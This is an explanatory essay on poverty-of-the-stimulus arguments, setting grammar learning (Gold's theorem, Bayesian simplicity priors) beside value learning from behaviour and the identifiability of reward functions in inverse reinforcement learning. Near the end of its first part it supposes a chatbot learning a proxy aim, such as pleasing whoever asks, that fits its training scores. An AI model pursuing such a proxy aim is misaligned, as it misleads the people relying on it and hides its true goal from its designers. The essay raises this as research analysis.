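# Poverty of the stimulus arguments and the learning of human values from data

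## The argument from limited data, in language and in values

The premise of a poverty of the stimulus argument is that a learner ends up knowing more than it could have learned from its observations alone. The conclusion is that the learner must have contributed something of its own. Linguists worked out the modern version to explain how children learn grammar. People who want machines to learn human values face a similar problem, because what a person does, says and chooses usually fits more than one account of what that person wants.

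The standard example is the English yes/no question. To turn "The man is happy" into a question, a speaker moves "is" to the front and gets "Is the man happy?" A child who hears many such sentences could conclude that the rule is to move the first auxiliary verb (a helper verb such as "is", "can" or "will") or that it is to move the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules give the same question when a sentence has only one auxiliary, but they give different questions for "The man who is tall is happy". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Is the man who tall is happy?", which English speakers reject, while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct question, "Is the man who is tall happy?" The example is Noam Chomsky's, and Michel Gondry's documentary about him later took its title from it, according to Westword's review.

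Questions that tell the two rules apart are rare. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, put them at 0.22% in their own count and cite an earlier figure of under 0.1% of the sentences in speech to children. Chomsky went further and said a person might go through life without hearing one. Yet children between three and five can already form these questions correctly, which needs explaining.

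### The argument in five steps

Chomsky noted in 1965 that the rule for forming questions depends on the structure of the sentence, and by the early 1970s he was using this rule as evidence for innate knowledge. Thomas (2002), in *Development of the concept of "the poverty of the stimulus"*, traces the standard version of the argument to a 1975 book and its name to *Rules and Representations* (1980). In the 1980 book, Chomsky presented the argument as a variant of a classical one in the theory of knowledge. That classical argument also covered values. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2010), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, mention Plato's case for innate principles of "geometry or morality".

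For all its fame, the argument went a long time without a clear statement. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, collected thirteen different claims that writers had mixed together under the name, from the speed with which children learn to the slips of the tongue in what they hear, and complained that nobody had laid out the reasoning. A version close to the one that Yang and colleagues give has five steps:

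1. The learner has a target, one correct hypothesis h₀. In the example, h₀ is the rule about the main auxiliary.
2. The target sits in a hypothesis space H = {h₀, h₁, …, hₙ}, which contains everything the learner could in principle conclude.
3. The data are finite, noisy and sometimes misleading, and they leave many of the rivals to h₀ standing.
4. Learners reliably arrive at h₀ all the same.
5. So something other than the data must favour h₀.

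That something is called a prior, or inductive bias. It is whatever makes a learner favour some hypotheses over others before it sees the data. Step 3 describes underdetermination, where several incompatible hypotheses fit the same data.

Step 5, as worded here, draws a weak conclusion. Yang and colleagues' version ends with a stronger one, that the learner must have biases specific to language. Pearl (2021), in *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears*, stops at "prior knowledge or abilities" and warns that "prior" does not mean "innate", since a child may bring to one task something it learned in another. Dupre, in *Innateness and Language*, treats the step from the weak conclusion to the strong one as a separate premise. If general learning mechanisms cannot get from the data to the target, then the learner must contribute something innate, but it takes a further argument to show that this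 contribution is specific to language.

Chomsky did have such an argument for the rule that forms yes/no questions in English. A rule that moves the first auxiliary requires only tracking word order. The correct rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary, requires knowing that phrases are nested inside other phrases, and nobody can hear that nesting. A learner who only preferred simple rules would therefore choose the first-auxiliary rule, but children don't make this mistake.

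The obvious objection is that children may not learn this rule in isolation. Linguists distinguish direct evidence, meaning examples of the pattern to be learned, from indirect evidence, meaning examples of related patterns from which a learner could infer it. A child hears few questions with two auxiliaries but many other sentences in which phrases behave as units. Perfors and colleagues argue that a learner who has to find a grammar for all of these sentences at once could discover phrase structure from ordinary speech, which would make the question rule easier to learn. Such a learner still has a prior, but a more general one.

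The argument also applies outside language. *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues, 2011), a defence of the argument co-written by Chomsky, describes an experiment in which novice honeybees could forage only on a few sunny late afternoons. When the bees were first let out in the morning, under heavy cloud, they found the food, and their dances back at the hive correctly gave its direction relative to a morning sun they had never seen. The experimenters controlled the data, so nobody can object that the bees had learned the sun's morning position from other experience.

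### The same argument about values

Suppose Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that Ben may want anchovies, or may want tuna and believe the can contains tuna. He may also be shopping for a friend. An observer who sees only the choice cannot tell which explanation is correct.

A few definitions make the parallel with grammar exact. A reward function is a rule that assigns each action in each situation a number for how good it is by the agent's own standards. A policy is a rule that determines which action an agent takes in each situation, or with what probability. An observer sees the results of Ben's policy but not his reward function. To connect the two, the observer needs a decision model, which is an assumed rule that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. Inverse reinforcement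 learning is the attempt to run the decision model backwards and infer the reward function from observed behaviour.

The simplest decision model says that people always take the action with the highest reward. The Boltzmann-rational model says that they choose better actions with higher probability. In a one-off choice, the probability of action a is proportional to exp(βR(a)), where R(a) is the reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If anchovies are worth 1 to Ben and tuna 0, he takes the anchovies about 73% of the time when β = 1 and more than 99% of the time when β = 5. Neither model accounts for a shopper who misreads the label. If Ben wanted tuna but took anchovies by mistake, an observer who relies on either model will wrongly conclude that he likes anchovies. This error is due to misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed decision model and how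 people really choose.

Current AI systems learn much of what they know about human preferences from comparisons. People judge which of two outputs is better, and engineers train a preference model (often called a reward model) to score outputs in line with those judgments. Suppose that in most of the comparisons the more accurate answer is also the longer one. Then "people want accuracy" and "people want length" fit the judgments almost equally well, and such comparisons are ambiguous in the same way that sentences with one auxiliary are for the child.

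So the first three steps also apply to values. The target is what a person values, the hypothesis space contains every combination of values, beliefs and habits of choice, and the data are consistent with many of these combinations. De Font-Reaulx adds that people never get to act on most of what they care about. For example, someone who has never encountered a scorpion has had no chance to run away from one, and no one has had a chance to respond to a technology that does not yet exist.

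Step 4 applies less well to machines. Researchers observe that children reliably succeed and have to explain why, whereas reliable success in machines is what designers hope for. The argument therefore becomes conditional. If a machine is to get human values right from these data, something besides the data has to favour the right answer.

People can infer some of a stranger's values without having met them. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. The proposed explanation is that people want most things as means to other things. Someone who gets a flu vaccination probably wants it to avoid flu, and a scorpion threatens the health that nearly everyone wants. A learner that assumes this structure can infer some values from others, which is again indirect evidence. The assumption is a prior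 about how wants are related, and it leaves open what people want in the first place.

### Why every learner needs a prior

Every serious position in this debate gives the learner some built-in assumptions. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why learners need them in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using an invented colour word. Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before some future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, so it is also grue. Each observation that supports "all emeralds are green" therefore also supports "all emeralds are grue". But the first claim implies that an emerald dug up after the date will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

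What counts as simple depends on the vocabulary the learner starts with. Grue seems complicated to English speakers, but a person who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, green otherwise) would find "green" complicated, because defining it in those terms requires mentioning the date.

Rules of grammar also have grue-like rivals. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, list a rule for forming questions that fronts the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number. The rule works for "The man is happy", where "is" comes third, but fails for "The old man is happy", where it comes fourth. Another rival fronts the main auxiliary in every sentence up to next Tuesday and the first auxiliary from then on, and no sentence heard before Tuesday counts against it. Legate and Yang argue that a learner who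 relied on data alone would have to eliminate all such rules, however odd.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in 1996, are a mathematical version of the same idea. Suppose a learner has seen the right answers to some yes/no cases, and three cases remain. There are eight possible combinations of answers to those three. Averaged over all eight, any set of predictions gets exactly half of the answers right, so even a clever method does no better than tossing a coin. A method can do better only if some of the eight combinations are more likely than others and it favours those, which amounts to having a prior.

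The theorem's average treats every possible world as equally likely, including the great majority in which the past has no bearing on the future. A very general prior, such as a preference for short descriptions in some reasonable vocabulary, is enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The theorem therefore does not support the idea that the prior must be about grammar or morality.

Both sides of the dispute over language accept that learners need some prior. Dupre dismisses the blank slate as incoherent and notes that empiricists such as Michael Tomasello credit children with innate systems for recognising patterns, reading minds and cooperating. Chomsky, in *Poverty of Stimulus*, calls the general gap between data and outcome "close to truism" for anything that grows, and treats the contribution of a specifically linguistic endowment as a narrower problem. The two sides disagree about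 how strong the prior must be, how specific it must be to the subject, and where it comes from. A prior can be specific to one subject, such as grammar or morality, without being innate, because the learner may have learned it from earlier data. For example, a language model trained on millions of novels and advice columns has acquired many assumptions about people before its first human comparison, without any engineer writing them in.

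### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that "the data are not enough" to learn human values may mean any of three things.

The claim may be about identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one hypothesis, or one class of hypotheses that are equivalent for the purpose. If a shopkeeper told you the total price of a loaf and a newspaper every day for a thousand years, and the prices never changed, you would still not know the price of the loaf. Behaviour similarly depends on both values and a decision model, and there is a theorem that unlimited behavioural data cannot separate the two if the decision model is unknown. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* poses the question for an idealised learner, which has infinite computing power and can put a person into any simulated situation, with false memories, to see what the person does.

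Identifiability depends on the kind of data and on what the learner may infer from it. Pullum and Scholz credit Robert Freidin with an example. Hearing "Is the man who is tall happy?" refutes the rule that the first auxiliary moves to form a question, but not the rule that any auxiliary may move. No correct English question can refute the second rule, because it permits all of them along with some ungrammatical ones. A learner who only discards hypotheses that the data contradict can therefore never reject it. Pearl describes how a probabilistic learner can favor the stricter rule. The permissive rule predicts some ungrammatical questions, and as these keep failing to appear, the stricter rule becomes more probable with every sentence.

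A more modest claim is that there is too little data. A coin's bias is uncertain after ten tosses but not after ten million. If human values are underdetermined only in this sense, the remedy is more data or better-chosen data, such as comparisons in which the accurate answer is the short one. Data that could not identify human values even in unlimited supply would also fail in small amounts, but a shortage of data is not evidence of a problem of identifiability.

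The most ambitious claim is that the learner needs a domain-specific prior and that someone, or evolution, must build it in. Neither of the other two claims implies it. A general prior might be enough, as might a specific one that the learner acquired elsewhere, or data of a different kind, such as the shopkeeper's receipt that would show the price of the loaf. Establishing the claim requires ruling out each of these alternatives, and most of the dispute in linguistics has been over them. Yang and colleagues, for instance, found that neural networks without built-in grammar do better than chance on the classic constructions after 10 million words, though they learn less efficiently than children do.

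### Where grammar and values differ

Linguists can check whether a learner has the right grammar, because speakers agree. Berwick and colleagues use the example "Can eagles that fly eat?" Competent speakers see, once they think about it, that this means "Are eagles that fly able to eat?" and cannot mean "Do eagles that are able to fly eat?", even though the second question is also coherent. Pullum and Scholz point out that if the decisive sentences are as rare as Chomsky said, people who learned the wrong rule could go unnoticed. But a researcher who suspects this can test people for it.

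For values there is often no such check, because people dispute what the right answer is. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who values smoking only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health. The target could be what the smoker wants or what they would want with true beliefs. Two observers could agree on everything the smoker has done or would do and still disagree about which of these is the target. Choosing between them requires a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what counts as a person's values or mistakes, which observed behaviour alone cannot supply.

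The discussion beneath *What is ambitious value learning?* shows how hard it is to find a safe assumption. One proposal was read as trusting what people say about how they want their lives to go, even if everything else they do might be a mistake. The participant who made it objected to this reading because they were almost certainly mistaken about how they wanted their own life to go, too. Others doubted that there is a "true" set of values to find, since the order in which a person meets two good arguments could change what they end up caring about.

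This difference is one of degree. Hardly anyone disputes the scorpion case, and a learner that got it wrong would have failed by any standard, but people agree most readily on easy questions.

The cases also differ in what follows from learning. A child who has worked out the question rule will use it, having no reason to form questions any other way. But a learner can know someone's values without wanting to promote them. A con artist, for example, may understand what the victim wants better than the victim's friends do. De Font-Reaulx assumes that the machine aims to maximise whatever values it has inferred. That is reasonable in a paper about inference, but someone would have to give a real system that goal.

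When engineers train a chatbot with a preference model, they first train the preference model to score outputs, then train the chatbot further to shift its policy towards outputs that score well. Even if the scores matched human judgment on every training example, the chatbot could still learn an aim that only went along with high scores during training, such as pleasing whoever is asking. Its good behaviour in training would fit that aim as well as the intended one. The chatbot is now in the position Ben was in at the shelf, and its designers are the observers who have to guess its aim from its choices.

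## Theorems about learning a grammar from examples

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that no learner can master certain collections of languages from examples alone, however many examples it gets. Many cognitive scientists read this theorem as mathematical support for innate grammar, and others attacked it for that reason. Johnson (2004) argues in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* that both sides misunderstood it. The proof is short and shows how much the result depends on what Gold counted as learning.

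### Gold's theorem

In Gold's model, a language is a set of sentences, each a finite string of symbols. The learner hears an endless sequence of sentences from one language, the target. The sequence, called a text, contains every sentence of the target at least once, in any order, and nothing else. After each sentence the learner guesses a language. It succeeds if at some point it guesses the target and never changes its guess afterward, which Gold called identification in the limit. The learner doesn't have to know that it has finished. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner succeeds on every text for every language in the class.

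Imagine some languages whose only word is "ha". The language L₁ contains one sentence, "ha". L₂ contains "ha" and "ha ha", L₃ adds "ha ha ha", and so on. One further language, L∞, contains every string of ha's, of any length. If somebody offers a learner that can supposedly learn all of these, an opponent can defeat it as follows:

1. Say "ha" over and over until the learner guesses L₁.
2. Alternate "ha" and "ha ha" until the learner guesses L₂.
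3. Carry on like this, adding one longer sentence each time the learner catches up.

If the learner gets stuck at stage n, the opponent repeats the sentences of Lₙ forever. This makes a legitimate text for Lₙ on which the learner never settles on Lₙ. If the learner always catches up, the opponent eventually says every string of ha's, which makes a legitimate text for L∞. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often on this text, so it never settles on L∞. Every learner therefore fails on some language in the class.

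The same trick works for any class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one, because the opponent can build the infinite language from larger and larger finite pieces. Finite-state grammars, which are about the simplest that linguists consider, generate all the finite languages and many infinite ones. Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, note that Gold's result therefore applies to them and to every more powerful family.

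Either half of such a class is easy to learn without the other. A learner who always guesses the set of sentences heard so far will succeed on every finite language, and one who always guesses L∞ will succeed on L∞. So the difficulty doesn't depend on how complicated any one language is, although Johnson found several authors who thought it did. A class with only one language is trivially learnable, however complicated that language is. An infinite class in which no two languages share a sentence is also trivially learnable, because the first sentence identifies the language.

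### The subset problem

A learner that guesses L∞ when the truth is L₃ will never discover the mistake, because every sentence it hears fits the guess. This subset problem arises whenever the target language is a subset of the learner's guess. Johnson gives the example of a child who learns a language with all the sentences of English plus some extra ones, such as "Kicked Mary the boy". No English sentence would contradict the child's grammar. Nor would any contradict the rule that any auxiliary may move to form a question.

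A learner who guesses too small a language is better off, since the next sentence outside that language will expose the mistake. Some linguists have therefore proposed that children always choose the most restrictive language that fits what they have heard. This works for L₁, L₂ and the other finite languages, but it fails for L∞, because the smallest language that fits any finite number of laughs is finite.

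Corrections would solve the problem. If a teacher also pointed out strings that are not in the language, the learner could guess L∞ until the teacher rejected a string, and then guess the smallest language containing every example it had heard. But Chater and Vitányi report that children get little correction and seem unwilling to use what they get. Nativists concluded that something within children must keep them from guessing too large a language.

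### What Gold asked of the learner

Johnson points out that Gold's proof covers every possible learner, including those with general biases such as a liking for simple rules. Attributing such biases to children therefore doesn't answer Gold, but it does help to require less of the learner.

Gold required the learner to succeed on every text, and his proof relies on texts that could have come from an opponent who times each new sentence to do the most damage, which no parent does. Johnson shows how harsh this requirement is by adding a deadline. If two languages share some sentences and the learner must settle on one within n sentences, the opponent can fill the first n places with shared sentences and then continue with whichever language the learner did not pick. So with a deadline, even a class of two languages is unlearnable, however large n is. Children do meet a deadline of sorts, and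 one estimate that Johnson cites is that they acquire their language after about 4.3 million sentences.

Gold also required the learner to get the language exactly right. Chater and Vitányi observe that two native speakers who differ over a single rule will disagree about infinitely many sentences, all those that involve the rule. By Gold's standard, a child who differed from its parents over one such rule would have failed to learn their language.

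Johnson proposes a more natural standard, on which a class of languages is learnable if almost any normal child, in almost any normal environment, acquires something close enough to the target between the ages of one and five. Children meet this standard, but Gold's theorem uses a different one, and neither standard implies the other. The argument for innate grammar rests on two claims, that children learn their language and that an unconstrained learner could not, and it works only if "learnable" means the same thing in both. I think this objection rules out using Gold's theorem on its own as evidence for nativism, though it leaves open how real children avoid guessing a language that is too large.

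### How silence becomes evidence

Suppose a narrow grammar allows 10 types of sentence and a broad grammar allows the same 10 plus 10 more. Under each grammar, all the types it allows are equally likely. A learner hears five sentences, drawn independently, and all five fit the narrow grammar. The probability of hearing those five is (1/10)⁵, or 1 in 100,000, under the narrow grammar and (1/20)⁵, or 1 in 3.2 million, under the broad one. The data therefore favour the narrow grammar by 2⁵ = 32 to 1.

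Under Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies this ratio by the prior odds, which are the odds it started with. If it began by thinking the broad grammar ten times as probable, perhaps because it is simpler, the odds are now 32 to 10 in favour of the narrow one. They would have been 10 to 8 against the narrow grammar after three sentences, and would be about 100 to 1 for it after ten. This is an example of the size principle, which states that when two hypotheses both fit the data, each new example favours the one that allows fewer possibilities. The learner needs more examples when the grammars are closer in size. If the broad grammar allowed 11 types instead of 20, the learner would need 25 sentences to overcome the same prior odds.

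This gives the learner a way to solve the subset problem without corrections. Pearl and Goldwater (2011) call the absence of expected sentences indirect negative evidence. Perfors and colleagues note that with enough data, the preference for the smaller language becomes as strict as the rule of always choosing the most restrictive one. With little data, the learner can still prefer a simple grammar to a more restrictive but more complicated one.

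In his Stanford doctoral thesis, *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, Horning (1969) applied this kind of reasoning to whole grammars. One of his examples is a sample of eight strings: b, bb, aa, aba, baba, abba, bbaba and aabb. Jerome Feldman had inferred from them a grammar that generates all strings with an even number of a's. Other grammars also fit the sample, and some are shorter, such as one that allows any string of a's and b's. But if that grammar generated strings with odd and even numbers of a's equally often, the probability that all eight would have an even number would be only 1 in 256.

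Each rule in Horning's grammars has a probability, and these probabilities determine how often each sentence should occur. Simpler grammars start with higher prior probability. If the examples are independent draws from such a grammar, a Bayesian learner can identify the language with probability approaching one. The learner need not find the grammar that produced the examples, only one that generates the same language. This doesn't conflict with Gold's result, because the misleading texts still exist but are vanishingly unlikely to come up by chance.

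### An ideal learner with a taste for simplicity

What people say next depends on what they have just said, so real sentences are not independent draws. Chater and Vitányi therefore assume only that some computable process, possibly mixed with chance, produces everything the learner hears. Their ideal learner considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, and gives a program of length l bits a weight of 2⁻ˡ. A 10-bit program gets about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. To predict what comes next, the learner takes a weighted average of these programs' predictions.

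The shortest grammar doesn't always give the shortest program, because the program must also reproduce the actual sentences. A grammar that allows everything is very short, but it does nothing to shorten the description of those sentences. In the example with 10 and 20 sentence types, specifying one sentence takes about 3.3 bits under the narrow grammar and 4.3 under the broad one. Prior odds of 10 to 1 against the narrow grammar correspond to a description about 3.3 bits longer. The narrow grammar saves one bit per sentence, so its total description is shorter from the fourth sentence on.

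Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this learner's squared prediction errors have a finite expected total, even over an infinite corpus. The bound on this total is proportional to K, the length in bits of the shortest program that captures the true process. The learner considers that program among others, so it gives any corpus at least 2⁻ᴷ times its true probability. Chater and Vitányi use this to bound overgeneralisation. If the input contains no errors, the probabilities the learner assigns to ungrammatical next words over the whole corpus have an expected total of at most K/ln 2, or about 1.44K.

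This result undercuts a common argument for innate constraints. English speakers accept "Who do you think will win?" but reject "Who do you think that will win?", and a well-known textbook argues that children must know such constraints innately because nobody tells them which sentences are bad. The ideal learner doesn't need to be told, because if it kept expecting the bad form, it would make prediction errors forever, which the theorem rules out.

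The result concerns identifiability, however, and gives little reassurance about how much data is needed. If K were a million bits, the bound would permit 1.44 million such errors, which over 10 million words is about one word in seven. K also has to cover everything that affects what people say, including their knowledge of the world. No computer can carry out the ideal learner's calculation exactly, so any real learner must approximate it, with no guarantee of doing equally well. Even the ideal learner only predicts behaviour. Learning a person's values requires identifying what produces the behaviour, and a preference for simplicity is not enough to do that.

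### A test on speech to one child

Perfors and colleagues asked what a learner of this general kind would conclude from speech that a child heard. They took what adults said to a boy, Adam, when he was between two and five, replaced each word with its part of speech, and removed ungrammatical sentences and some of the most complex kinds. This left 21,671 utterances of 2,336 types.

They then compared grammars with and without nested phrases. A context-free grammar can define a noun phrase once and reuse it anywhere, including inside another phrase. A regular grammar can only extend a sentence in one direction, so it has to repeat many of its rules for different positions. At the extremes were a memorised list of all 2,336 types and a grammar that lets any part of speech follow any other. Neither general kind of grammar had a head start, but within each kind simpler grammars had higher prior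 probability. On the full set of sentence types, the best hand-written grammars scored as follows, in natural logarithms, where a number closer to zero is better:

| Grammar | Rules | Simplicity (log prior) | Fit (log likelihood) | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Memorised list | 2,336 | −67,612 | −18,118 | −85,730 |
| Anything goes | 25 | −257 | −40,108 | −40,365 |
| Best regular | 169 | −2,083 | −25,696 | −27,779 |
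| Best context-free | 120 | −1,567 | −26,111 | −27,678 |

The context-free grammar fits the sentences slightly worse than the regular one but is simpler by a larger margin. Its log probability is 101 higher, which makes it more than 10⁴³ times as probable. With only the eight most frequent sentence types, the memorised list scored best, and grammars with nested phrases did better as the sentences became more varied. When the researchers divided the speech by Adam's age rather than by sentence frequency, a context-free grammar scored best even on the first hour of recordings.

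The winning grammar also accepted "Can eagles that are alive fly?", although no question of that form occurred in the data, and it rejected "Are eagles that alive can fly?" Unlike the regular grammars, it could combine its rules for simple questions and relative clauses, because it treated "eagles that are alive" as a phrase.

A nativist can reply that the researchers did the hard part by supplying the candidate grammars, so the learner only had to choose among them and did not have to invent nested phrases. Perfors and colleagues accept that their learner must be able to represent nested phrases, and that they have not shown how a child could search the enormous space of possible grammars. They answer that nesting is useful for much besides language, such as family trees and plans, so the ability to represent it need not be specific to grammar. This seems a fair defence of their conclusion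 that a child needs no built-in preference for nested phrases in language, but it doesn't show that a child who starts without a list of candidate grammars would find the right one.

Another weakness has more to do with sampling than with innateness. The table counts each type of sentence once. When the researchers counted all 21,671 utterances, including repeats, the best regular grammar won by about 10,000, far more than the context-free grammar's lead in the table. Counting repeats gave fit much more weight relative to simplicity. But people presumably don't compose "How's it going?" from scratch each time, so the repeats may not be separate evidence about the grammar. The researchers tried a model in which speakers can either build a sentence or reuse one from memory. The context-free grammar won again, by about 300, though they could search only some of the possibilities. So the same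 speech supported opposite conclusions, depending on how the learner assumed the sentences were produced.

### Silence about values

A preference model has one advantage over Gold's learner, because the output people reject in a comparison works as a kind of correction. A machine that learns only by watching what people do gets no such correction and has to draw conclusions from what they never do.

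Suppose a learner watches a woman eat five vegetarian dinners in a canteen that normally offers 20 dishes, 10 of them with meat. If the full menu was available every night, and she was equally likely to choose any dish she was willing to eat, the dinners favour "she avoids meat" over "she eats anything" by 32 to 1, just as the five sentences favoured the narrow grammar. Researchers have applied the same arithmetic to how people learn moral rules.

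But perhaps the kitchen had run out of meat that week. Then each dinner had a probability of 1 in 10 under either hypothesis, and the odds should not change. A machine without this information would still arrive at 32 to 1. Those odds would double with each further dinner in the same canteen, so more observation would only increase the error. To interpret the missing meat, the machine needs the menu as well as a list of what she ate.

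## Theorems about reward functions when the decision model is known

In the canteen example, the machine went wrong because it lacked information about the menu. Suppose it now has the menu, the consequences of every choice, and the exact rule by which the person turns values into choices, and can observe the person indefinitely. It still usually cannot recover the person's reward function from behaviour in a single environment. People choose partly for what comes next, so a choice reflects both how good an action is in itself and how good a position it leaves them in. Observing more of the same choices does not separate the two.

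### A model of choices with consequences

To make this exact, researchers use a Markov decision process, which is a simple model of someone who makes one choice after another. It has five parts:

- a set of states, which are the situations the person can be in
- a set of actions
- the transition dynamics, written T(s′|s,a), which give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which measures patience
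- a reward function

With γ = 0.5, a reward counts half as much if it comes one step later and a quarter as much if it comes two steps later. The first four parts make up the environment. The person wants the largest possible discounted sum of rewards, and a policy that achieves it is optimal.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. A reward function qualifies if someone following the policy could never do better by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. A constant reward, which represents caring about nothing, always qualifies. If every action in every state is worth 3, all plans are equally good, so any behaviour is optimal.

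Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that more experiments do not rule out a constant reward, which would mean the person has no preferences. Such a person may happen to behave exactly like someone with preferences, so a learner that always recognised indifference would misjudge some people who are not indifferent. Amin and Singh therefore require the learner to succeed only when the true reward is not constant.

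The learner also doesn't need to find the right units for the rewards. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, never changes which policy is optimal. If four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the person will behave as if the rewards were 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The difference is like that between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity representational. No experiment can remove it, but it doesn't affect anything of interest.

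Experimental ambiguity, as Amin and Singh call it, matters more. It arises when two reward functions explain the behaviour in one environment equally well but would lead to different behaviour in another. For example, a mouse that always runs to the near end of a maze may like the food there best, or it may prefer the food at the far end but not by enough to justify the longer run. A psychologist can find out by moving a wall so that both ends are equally far away. Amin and Singh prove that a learner who can choose any transition dynamics can remove all the experimental ambiguity, and that the number of experiments it needs grows only logarithmically. If the learner has to pick from a fixed list of environments, a good strategy is to next try the one it expects to reveal the most.

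### One free number for every state

A perfect optimiser's choices show which action is best but not by how much. Noisy choices reveal more, because an observer who knows β can infer how strongly Ben prefers anchovies to tuna from how often he picks them.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, asked how far such noisy choices narrow down the reward function when actions have consequences. In their decision model, the person maximises reward plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of each choice. Entropy measures how evenly the person spreads the choice over the available actions, so the bonus keeps every action in play. The resulting policy is

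π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − v(s)) / λ), where Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′).

Here f is the reward function, and v(s) is the value of being in state s, including the value of what is likely to follow. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The parameter λ corresponds to 1/β, and the model reduces to the Boltzmann-rational model when there is only a single choice.

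Solving for the reward gives

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) + v(s).

An observer who knew v could compute the reward function from this formula. But Cao and colleagues prove that v can be any function, so behaviour gives no information about it. Whatever number you assign to each state, the formula produces a reward function under which the person behaves exactly as observed and your numbers are the correct values of the states. The proof is by contradiction. If the true values differed from your numbers, discounting would require any gap between them to be smaller than itself, which is impossible.

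Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The policy supplies k − 1 independent numbers per state, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves n free numbers, one per state. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the learner has to find 10,000 rewards from 9,000 independent numbers, however long it watches.

Practical algorithms have to fill in these missing numbers, and they often do so implicitly. Cao and colleagues note that maximum entropy methods, a popular family, in effect treat all states as equally valuable, which amounts to assuming that the person never looks ahead.

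### An example with two rooms

Suppose Maya spends each hour in room A or room B. At the end of the hour she either stays or moves to the other room. Her discount factor is 0.5, λ is 1, and in both rooms she stays half the time and moves half the time.

If v is 0 in both rooms, every action has a reward of log 0.5, or −0.693. Call this the flat reward. (The negative number does not mean that Maya is unhappy. Choosing evenly earns her an entropy bonus of 0.693 each hour, so the total comes to zero.) Now let v be 0 in A and 2 in B. The formula then gives a different set of rewards, which we can call lopsided:

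| Room and action | Flat reward | Lopsided reward | Discounted value of next room (lopsided) | Total (lopsided) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A, stay | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| A, move | −0.693 | −1.693 | 1 | −0.693 |
| B, stay | −0.693 | 0.307 | 1 | 1.307 |
| B, move | −0.693 | 1.307 | 0 | 1.307 |

Under the lopsided reward, moving out of A earns Maya 1 point less than staying. But it takes her to B, which is worth 2 points in an hour's time and so 1 point now, and this makes up the difference. In B, moving earns her 1 point more than staying, but she gives up a future worth 1 point. She therefore splits her choices evenly in both rooms, just as she does under the flat reward, and an observer could not learn whether she would rather be in B, however long they watched her.

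Now somebody jams the door of room A, so that Maya ends the hour in A whether she tries to move or not. Both actions lead to the same future, so only the immediate rewards matter. The two reward functions made identical predictions for all the old data, but here their predictions differ. Maya still chooses to stay 50% of the time under the flat reward, but 73% of the time under the lopsided one.

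This is why an observer might want the reward function rather than just a record of what people do. Cao and colleagues compare the problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic forecasting. Lucas argued that people change how they decide when the government changes its policy, so a pattern that held under the old policy may not hold under the new one. To predict what Maya will do behind a jammed door, the observer needs to know what she cares about, and her behaviour when the door works isn't enough to determine that.

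### When the ambiguity is harmless

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) let the reward depend on both the action and the state it leads to, and worked out exactly which changes to the reward function leave behaviour the same. For people who choose noisily in either of the two standard ways (Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising), there are two such changes.

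One change that leaves behavior the same is potential shaping, which replaces the reward R(s,a,s′) with R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Shaping the flat reward with Φ = −v gives the lopsided reward. The other change redistributes reward over next states. If an action leads to two outcomes with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 have the same average as rewards of 0 and 4, so the person behaves the same way under either. Redistribution can also assign any reward to an outcome that never happens.

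Neither shaping nor redistribution does any harm as long as the machine uses the reward function in the environment where it learned that function. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, shaping adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) on the first step, γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) on the second, and so on. In the sum, each positive term cancels the negative term of the next step, leaving only −Φ(s₀). All plans that start in the same state therefore gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. In Maya's case, the lopsided reward adds 2 to every future that starts in B and nothing to any future that starts in A. Redistribution doesn't change averages, so it doesn't affect the ranking either.

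A machine trained on Maya's behaviour could therefore pick either of these reward functions and still rank every policy as she does, as long as the doors keep working. This guarantee covers more than imitation, because the machine could use the learned reward to compare policies that Maya has never tried. The guarantee requires noisy choices. If a woman always drinks tea when offered tea, coffee or bleach, and never makes mistakes, her behaviour shows that tea is best but not whether coffee is better than bleach. Skalse and Abate prove that perfectly optimal behaviour generally identifies the best policies but not the ranking of the rest.

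### When the environment changes

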